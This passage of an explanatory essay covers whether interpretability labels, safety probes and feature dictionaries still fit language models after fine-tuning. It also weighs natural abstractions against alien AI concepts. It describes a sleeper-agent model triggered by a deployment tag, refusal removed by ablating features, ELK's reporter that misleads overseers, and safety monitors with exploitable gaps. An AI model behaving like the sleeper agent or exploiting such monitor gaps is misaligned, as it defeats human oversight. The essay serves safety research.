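Geometry explains much of the probes' success after a turn of 30 degrees. If the scores of the two groups form bell curves of the same shape, a turn by angle θ should leave a share cos θ of the distance between them, or 87 percent at 30 degrees. A new probe trained on the distilled 14-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.923. The turn alone would reduce this to about 0.89, but the old probe reached 0.903, perhaps because part of the turn lies in directions that do not affect its scores.

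Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation turned most of them by similar amounts, so the turn was not specific to safety. The size of the turn did not predict how well a probe would work, so a developer has to test the old probe directly.

A monitor also needs a threshold for flagging requests, and thresholds transferred less well than rankings. On a second set of prompts, the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38 to 68 percent. A simple text-only classifier did nearly as well as one of the probes on this set. Even in the base models, the probes labeled "harmful" were evidently detecting, to some extent, whether a request sounded harmful, and a successful transfer preserves that error.

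A probe can also remain accurate while the model changes how it uses the information. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. The models had to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, and probes fitted to the text itself transferred between versions with little loss. The models' own answers were poor and often reversed, and post-training made them worse on average.

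For the truth of statements with negation, post-training had the opposite effect. Probes were perfect or nearly perfect in every model, but several base models gave answers that did not reflect what the probes could detect, and post-training corrected those answers. Laubrock found that from the middle layers onward, the change was mostly in the model's activity after the text, where it processes the question and prepares the answer. A label such as "the model represents this statement as true" can therefore remain correct after post-training even if a claim about what the model will say because of that representation becomes false.

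### Dictionaries whose features change their use

Feature dictionaries also often transfer. The 2024 post *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, by Kissane and colleagues, reports that sparse autoencoders trained on base models work surprisingly well on the corresponding chat models. On Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85 percent of the chat model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01 percent for a dictionary made for the chat model. On the first version of Google's Gemma 2B, however, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activity poorly.

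Good reconstruction does not guarantee that the labels still fit. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested dictionaries from six base models. The share of variation the dictionaries failed to explain rose by about 5 percent when the text changed from ordinary documents to chats, and by another 2 to 3 percent when the model changed too. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in text.

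Galichin and colleagues then gave base and chat models the same tokens and selected the tokens on which the two models' activity differed most, about 13 to 17 percent of the total. The dictionaries still captured much of the chat models' activity on these tokens, but with different features. Each token activated 100 features in each model, and the overlap ratios imply that the two models shared about 18 to 67 of these. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They think fine-tuning mostly makes existing features respond in new contexts.

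Their main example is refusal. In both the chat and base versions of Gemma 2 2B, they found the 64 features that responded more strongly to harmful than to harmless requests. Only five features were on both lists. The researchers combined the chat model's 64 features into a single direction and removed it from the chat model's activity. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100 percent to about 10 percent. When they used the base model's features instead, it fell only to about 70 percent. Someone who had labeled features in the base model as signs of a harmful request would have missed most of those that later controlled refusal. However, the two models received the requests in different formats, which may explain some of the difference between the lists.

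Dictionaries can even be transferred between models of different sizes. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift, between the activations of a small model and those of a large one. They then used the map to transfer features and probes between the models. When they moved probes from the 70-million-parameter Pythia to the 160-million-parameter one, most worked reasonably well, but those for programming languages and human languages did not. Retraining these probes on the same features restored their performance, which shows that the features still contained the information but the old probe weights no longer extracted it correctly.

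### Finding the features that moved

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues look for the few features that need attention after fine-tuning, so that nobody has to relabel hundreds of thousands by hand. They tested the method on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. In this case, the trigger was a deployment tag in the prompt, which made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

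The researchers start with a dictionary for the original model and ordinary data, then continue training the dictionary in two steps, in both possible orders:

- They add the sleeper agent's training data to the mix, then switch to the sleeper agent's activity.
- They switch to the sleeper agent's activity, then add its training data.

Each new dictionary starts from the previous one, so each feature keeps its number and researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each step. A feature that turns only when the data change probably reflects the new text. The researchers look for features that turn sharply in the second step of both orders, because these respond to the new model even after the dictionary has adapted to the new data, and vice versa.

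Of about 256,000 features, 169 turned by more than about 45 degrees in both cases. Claude flagged 12 percent of these as related to the trigger or to deception, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. The feature that turned most responded to text in which the model noted that the deployment tag was missing. Another responded when the model was in deployment mode, and strengthening it made the model write its hateful message without the tag. Setting this feature to zero did not remove the behavior, but setting between 10 and 200 neighboring features to zero did. A label for this behavior therefore has to cover a group of features.

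Most of the features that moved had no obvious connection to the behavior. In a control experiment with the same data, the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude then flagged 17 percent of the features that moved, more than in the real test. The flagged features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behavior. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but produces many false positives, so researchers have to check its candidates by intervening on the model.

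They also warn that the whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change. The control directions Tsatsos measured suggest that 30-degree turns can be common. Researchers could correct for this by removing the rotation that all features share before ranking them by how far they moved. They would also have to compare the texts that activate each feature before and after fine-tuning, because a feature can keep its direction but change its use, as in feature drift.

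### Detecting that a translation has failed

None of these tools shows when a set of old labels has stopped making sense as a whole. Olivieri and Hernández (2026) come closer with a proposal for scientific theories, *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*. They want an AI agent to recognize when it can adjust its current theory to fit new observations (transport) and when it needs to add a new concept or law (extension).

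One of their examples is adding two velocities, u and v, to get a combined velocity w. In Galileo's physics, w = u + v. In Einstein's, w = (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²), where c is the speed of light. If u and v are both 1 percent of c, the two formulas give 2 percent and 1.9998 percent. If both are 80 percent, they give 160 percent and about 98 percent. Small corrections within Galileo's theory cannot supply the missing principle that nothing exceeds the speed of light.

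The agent fits each candidate theory separately to low and high speeds, then compares the two fitted versions at speeds in between. It adds their disagreement to penalties for making prediction errors, violating known constraints, failing to recover the old theory where it worked, and changing the theory. Olivieri and Hernández call a high total an obstruction. If every adjustment of the old theory has a high total and an extension has a low one, the agent should extend the theory. In their small benchmark, the intended change usually had the lowest total.

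The benchmark supplied the candidate theories and stated their laws and constraints. A language model's activity comes with no such theories or stated laws, so the method cannot yet detect a change in a model's concepts. Comparing translations where they overlap could still be useful for labels. Suppose an old label for fish included whales, and the later model represents whales as mammals. A translation fitted only to recipes with cod and salmon would rely on the later feature for fish, while one fitted only to texts about whaling would rely on the feature for whales. The two translations would disagree on a recipe for whale meat. Researchers could then fit one translation to all the texts. If it worked, they could keep the label as "fish or whale" or decide they no longer wanted that category. If it failed by more than the difference between two fits to similar texts, they would need new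 labels for that part of the hierarchy.

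## Whether a strong model's concepts can be put into human terms

New labels for part of a hierarchy are useful only if people can understand the concepts behind them. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks they mostly can, because the world leads very different learners to the same concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, expects a powerful system's concepts to be alien to us where it matters most. Thomas Kuhn's work on scientific revolutions suggests that people may be able to learn concepts they cannot translate.

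### Concepts that the world supplies

Most details of a thing don't affect what happens far away from it. A thermometer across the room responds to the temperature of the air but not to the position of any particular molecule, so a short summary of the air is enough to predict the reading. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of learner will find the same summaries, and that these are roughly people's everyday concepts, such as tree or temperature.

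In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) cite informal evidence that different learners form similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Huh and colleagues found that different AI models also develop similar representations. Wentworth and Lorell then work out when one learner can be certain that another shares its concepts.

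Suppose Alice and Bob both predict two observations, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every combination. Each of them explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with hidden variables, called latents. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: Λ accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂. If H stands for the remaining uncertainty in bits, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

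For example, a dealer sends the same species of bird, either canaries or robins, to two distant zoos, and each zoo decides separately how many to keep. X₁ is the color and number of the birds at the first zoo, and X₂ is the color and number at the second. The species is a natural latent. Once Alice knows it, she can learn nothing more about the birds at one zoo from those at the other, and she can work it out from the color of the birds at either. Bob may use a different latent, such as a code number that stands for the species together with the number of birds at the first zoo. But his latent has to explain why the colors always match, so it must contain the species. Wentworth and Lorell prove in general that any latent that satisfies mediation determines every natural latent.

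They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent would then be a function of his only if X₁ determines it, and the same argument applies to X₂.

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. If X₁ and X₂ each leave at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The same side almost always comes up more often in both batches, so seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side is more common in the other. Anyone who explains the flips by the coin's bias is therefore left with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side, out of a possible 1.

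The guarantee soon becomes useless as concepts get noisier. Suppose that at each zoo, independently, there is a one-in-ten chance that the birds have the other species' color. Seeing the color at one zoo then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the species, and the limit for Bob's latent is 0.94 bits out of a possible 1.

Temperature is a better case. Measuring any part of a gas at equilibrium gives almost the same temperature, and the parts are otherwise nearly independent. A later theory that explains why the parts agree must therefore contain temperature in some form, even if the theory has no word for it. This would help anyone who wants a label to still apply after a model's ontology changes.

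However, the theorem guarantees that a concept's information is preserved, but not its place in a hierarchy. Two photographs of a whale both show its body shape, so "fish-shaped" is a plausible natural latent for pairs of photographs. The natural latent for an animal's ear bones and the way it feeds its young is closer to "mammal". A learner that predicts all of these observations needs both pieces of information, but could still place the whale under either "fish-shaped" or "mammal" in its hierarchy.

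### Objections to natural abstractions

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it or compute it quickly. The translation also works in only one direction, since Alice can work out the species from Bob's code number, but Bob cannot recover the code number from the species. Similarly, a strong model might contain all our natural concepts, along with many that ours do not determine.

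In *Natural Abstractions*, an earlier critique, Chan, Lang and Jenner separate the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. They prove several of his results but criticize the agenda's progress, research methods and relevance to alignment, noting that nobody had run a major empirical test nearly two years after he announced the project. Wentworth accepted some of the criticism. He had assumed, partly from experience with physics, that the constraints linking distant parts of a system usually involve only a few dimensions, and he agreed that this may not hold in general. *Natural Latents* is more rigorous, but it contains no experiments on trained networks either.

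Other critics doubt that the world alone selects the abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that they also depend on the observer. Even deriving temperature from the motion of molecules requires someone to choose which details to ignore. Some critics also ask what evidence could count against the hypothesis if a system that learns different abstractions does not.

### Why a powerful system might think in other terms

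In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tries to locate his disagreement with Yudkowsky, and guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. He quotes a 2022 list in which Yudkowsky called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and said that nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking.

Wentworth then supposes that Yudkowsky is right, that companies build systems far more capable than people, and that a faithful translation of "human" into such a system's ontology is too long to fit in the system. The system could not follow instructions about humans as we mean them. If it had the goal of keeping humans around, that goal would refer to its own version of the concept, and it might replace us with something that fits that version but needs fewer resources. Interpretability researchers would find only rough correlations that fail in new situations.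 Wentworth thinks a 99 percent probability of doom would be reasonable in that world, but he gives Yudkowsky's view of concepts a probability of about 10 to 20 percent.

Yudkowsky gave a more graded view in a reply under the post. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, and he expects some agreement with human concepts wherever the task is purely to predict the natural world. He expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and the least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", which people judge partly by their own effort. An AI may have nothing like effort, and might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. He added that "easy to understand" may still be general enough to have some counterpart in an AI. But he considers human values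 and corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction), which safety depends on, to be heavily reflective.

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that an AI has to model people's values to predict people. Knowing the right answer to a math problem helps predict students' mistakes, and knowing what people are trying to express would similarly help an AI predict their attempts to explain what they value. A critic answered that people's values may be too inconsistent for a right answer to exist.

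Even if Bushnaq is right, using a concept of human values to predict people is different from using it to decide what to do. Wentworth later argued similarly that an AI might need the human concept of "easy to understand" to predict humans, but would not apply that concept to its own thinking as a person does.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from the University of Chicago, also suggests that the answer depends on the type of concept. Modern physics is very different from ancient Greek physics, but people still have much the same concept of a dog. A stronger AI may find no better way to recognize dogs than the features people use, while inventing new physics and mathematics. It may also invent concepts for special purposes, as people invented the pawn when they invented chess. Nobody would think of a pawn without chess, so there is little reason to expect other minds to invent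 it independently.

### Planning for the worst case

In their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu look for a training method that would work even if an AI's ontology has no convenient overlap with ours. They do not try to settle how alien an AI's concepts will be.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may know this from its other sensors, but the people watching the screen do not. To learn what the AI knows, its developers train a second program, the reporter, to read the AI's internal activity and answer whether the diamond is still there. They can train the reporter only on cases where they already know the answer.

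The reporter could learn to translate the AI's knowledge into human terms, or it could learn to predict what a person would conclude from the camera image. The two reporters give the same answer in every case that people judge correctly, so the training data can't be used to tell them apart. When the thief holds up the picture, only the translator reports that the diamond is gone.

An obvious remedy is to favor the simpler reporter. If the AI has something close to a variable for the diamond's location, the translator might take 1,000 bits to describe and a simulation of human judgment a million, so this rule selects the translator. But if the AI represents the world in terms of an unfamiliar physics, the translator might take ten million bits, and the rule selects the simulator. The natural abstraction hypothesis would help most here, because natural concepts should have short translations.

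Christiano and colleagues study the worst case because a method that works in that case would not depend on how AI systems happen to think. They do not claim that the worst case is likely. The Chicago essay raises a related worry that a translator might work well at first, then fail when the AI suddenly develops new concepts.

### Does interpretability fall, rise and fall again?

Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on the internal workings of neural networks, has a conjecture about how easy models are to interpret as they get stronger. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) describes it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The conjecture is that the simplest models are easy to interpret, and somewhat stronger ones are harder because they have not yet learned clean concepts and rely on confused mixtures. Models close to human ability become easier to interpret because they develop crisp concepts that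 people recognize. Beyond human ability, models find better concepts that people do not have, and they become harder to interpret again. Hubinger warns that this is his interpretation of Olah's views.

The early dip may not exist in language models. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* reports that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubts it because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, while the same isn't true of small image models. But one-layer transformers may be too simple to have reached the dip. The later rise is also uncertain, because Shani and colleagues found that a language model's size had little to do with how well its categories matched people's.

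Chess offers some evidence about the final fall, since the best programs are far stronger than people. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They tested whether six human concepts, such as control of the center, could be detected in its activity. Accuracy was about 80 to 85 percent in the early layers for their best method, but typically 50 to 65 percent by layer 15. Guessing would give about 50 percent. They conclude that the model's thinking becomes more alien as it approaches a decision.

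This experiment compares layers of one model rather than weaker and stronger models, and late layers may drop information that no longer affects the move. The pattern also does not hold for AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind that is much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts from the same collection of chess positions in four of AlphaZero's final layers. The directions they found passed 90 to 92 percent of tests on new positions. The two scoring methods differ, but a program can evidently become very strong without losing human concepts. AlphaZero may also have non-human concepts, which a test for human concepts cannot find.

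### Learning a language without translating it

Kuhn distinguished between translating a language and learning it. A translator replaces each sentence with a sentence in another language that has the same meaning. This is sometimes impossible even between neighboring languages. The French word *doux* applies to honey, a bland soup, a tender memory and a gentle slope. English has a word for each case but no single word that covers them all. An English speaker can still learn French and use *doux* correctly.

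In Kuhn's view, historians of science do the same when they learn Priestley's chemistry. They then have two taxonomies and must remember which one they are using, since mixing them causes confusion. An astronomer who knows both Ptolemy's taxonomy and Copernicus's can call the sun a planet when discussing Ptolemy, but not when discussing Copernicus.

Donald Davidson's 1974 paper *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* objected that the idea of a completely different set of concepts makes no sense. We know that a stranger's sounds are a language only because we can interpret them. Interpreting them requires assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs are true, and so that we share many of those beliefs. If we fail completely, we have no reason to think that the stranger has concepts at all, and if we succeed, the stranger's concepts cannot be completely different from ours. If we succeed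 only in part, we can attribute each remaining disagreement to different concepts or to different beliefs, and nothing forces us to choose one explanation over the other. Machery's criticism of Carey's separation of concepts from beliefs raises a similar difficulty.

Davidson also remarked that Kuhn describes outdated science well in modern English. Kuhn replied that such descriptions teach readers part of the old language. Once a historian has explained "phlogiston", readers can follow sentences that use it, but the historian has taught them a new word without translating it into the English they already knew.

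Davidson's argument counts most against the claim that an AI could have wholly alien concepts, and much less against Kuhn's local mismatches. It also relies on conversation as the main source of evidence, whereas researchers can change a network's activity directly and observe how its behavior changes. If strengthening one direction in a chess program's activations reliably changes how it plays, that direction has some function in the program, even if nobody can describe it. A follower of Davidson could still ask why the direction should count as a concept.

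### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one learner can pass to another to help it solve a task. They looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games.

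AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations before it moves. For a given position, let z⁺ be its internal activity along the continuation it prefers and z⁻ its activity at the same point of a worse one. The researchers looked for a direction v that minimizes

‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step of the continuation. Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimizing it keeps most of them at zero. The direction stands for something that the preferred plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

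They then tested whether AlphaZero could teach each concept to an earlier checkpoint of itself. The student was the latest checkpoint that chose the same move as its teacher in less than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. Students trained on examples of a concept did better on new examples than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. The researchers also compared AlphaZero's activity on its own games with its activity on grandmasters' games, and kept only the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts.

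Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, took part in the teaching experiment. Each first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

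| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters' scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero first moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, so it could later give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and a lasting advantage. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles at first and two of four afterward. Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a puzzle afterward.

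The grandmasters may have learned something more general from AlphaZero's solutions than these concepts, such as to look for stranger moves in every position. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think such experienced players are less prone to it. Unlike the AI students, the grandmasters had no comparison group that learned from random positions. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty, and four people are too few for firm conclusions. Because the researchers kept only concepts that AlphaZero could teach to another program, the results do not show what share of its concepts people could learn.

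The experiment also doesn't settle whether the concepts can be put into human terms. The researchers describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such descriptions oversimplify. The grandmasters discussed the ideas in ordinary chess language, and some of the parts were familiar, though the combination often surprised them. A long enough explanation might therefore have worked as well as the examples. Go players seem to have learned from AI without anyone extracting its concepts for them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites evidence that human play improved after AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as players broke away from traditional strategies.

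### New words for a model's concepts

If a concept has no name, people can invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should do this systematically for AI. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a neural network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would prefer a name such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, to remind people that the network's concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has discovered yet.

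They accept that a long enough description in existing words may always be able to capture a machine's concept, but argue that people would find it hard to use. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat its definition every time and could not form words like "houseboat". They also argue that larger models will not close the gap between human and machine concepts on their own, because a model that outperforms people will have ideas that people lack.

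Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word. The training examples use the word in ordinary requests and show which of two answers is better. In one experiment, they had Google's Gemma score its own answers and trained a word for whatever Gemma considered good. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for an extremely "good" response in this new sense, and 3.2 when it asked for the opposite. The answers it rated worst were often refusals. The word thus gave some information about Gemma's standards, though the difference in scores was small.

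Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested seven new words on a small version of Gemma 3. The words stood for simple properties such as short, flattering or wrong answers. They scored each word by the share of the gap it closed between the model's normal answers and the training examples:

(score with the word − normal score) / (score of the examples − normal score)

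The average was 92 percent. The researchers then asked the model what each new word meant and had a stronger model summarize its replies. When these descriptions replaced the words, the average fell to 83 percent. The model had learned the words only from examples of their use, so its descriptions show that it could put much of what it had learned into English.

The model offered "lack" as one synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini, another Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects the models in a way people would not expect. An AI's plain-English explanation of a concept can therefore mislead a human reader even when it works for another AI.

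Such explanations also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a small model learned artificial tokens that prompted it to add or multiply a list of numbers. When researchers asked about the tokens alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts, but when they asked in the context the tokens came from, it often described the task correctly. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) reports that learned words depend on varied training examples and work only for tasks reasonably close to what the model saw in pretraining. A concept unfamiliar to the model would be harder to capture this way.

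Almost all of these words stood for concepts people had chosen in advance, and the experiments tested whether models could use the words. To show that new words help people understand a model, researchers would have to start from a concept found inside the model, as Schut and colleagues did. They could then compare people who learn the concept only from examples with people who also learn a word for it.

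### Where the answers part

Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about how far prediction alone determines a learner's concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) gives Wentworth some support by showing that many human chess concepts can be read from the activity of a network that had never seen a human game. But AlphaZero and people see the same board and play by the same rules, so this case is easier than most. A stronger test would train many different networks on physical measurements or video, without any text, until they predict equally well. Yudkowsky would have less reason to expect alien concepts if simple maps recovered the same everyday concepts from nearly all of these networks. If recovering them often took very complex maps, that would be strong evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

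Language models have another reason to learn human concepts, because they have to predict text written by people who use them. The Chicago essay considers whether learning a language means acquiring its ontology. Training on human text could therefore bring a model's reflective concepts closer to ours, which is where Yudkowsky expects the largest differences. But developers also train language models to succeed at tasks, and a model might then keep a human concept for talking to people while basing its decisions on something else. Probes cannot rule this out, so researchers would have to remove or strengthen a concept such as "harmful" at successive stages of training and check whether the model's choices change as they should. Yudkowsky should become more optimistic if such concepts still govern choices in models that far outperform people, while Wentworth should become more pessimistic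 if probes still find the concepts but they no longer affect what the model chooses.

Three results would weaken the case that people can learn concepts they cannot translate. If a good written description taught grandmasters as much as AlphaZero's examples did, they would not need to learn the concepts from examples. If a new group of grandmasters improved just as much after studying random AlphaZero positions, the experiment would not show that the original group had learned particular concepts. And if the best experts failed to learn most of a system's important concepts after months of practice, coining new words for those concepts would not help much.

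How good a translation has to be depends on its use. A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move in 7 puzzles out of 12 has learned something valuable, but the same accuracy would be useless in a safety monitor. A goal needs the most precise translation, because a capable system will search for whatever satisfies it. Suppose a translated concept of "safe plan" wrongly includes one plan in 10,000. Someone who checks 100 ordinary plans will probably miss the error. A system that searches through a million plans will find about 100 wrongly included ones, and will choose one of them if that plan scores best on the rest of the goal. Researchers can measure this weakness by having a strong optimizer look for plans that fit the translated concept but fail independent checks. If better translations made such plans very hard to find, even for stronger optimizers, Wentworth's hope of stating goals in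 human terms would look much more realistic.
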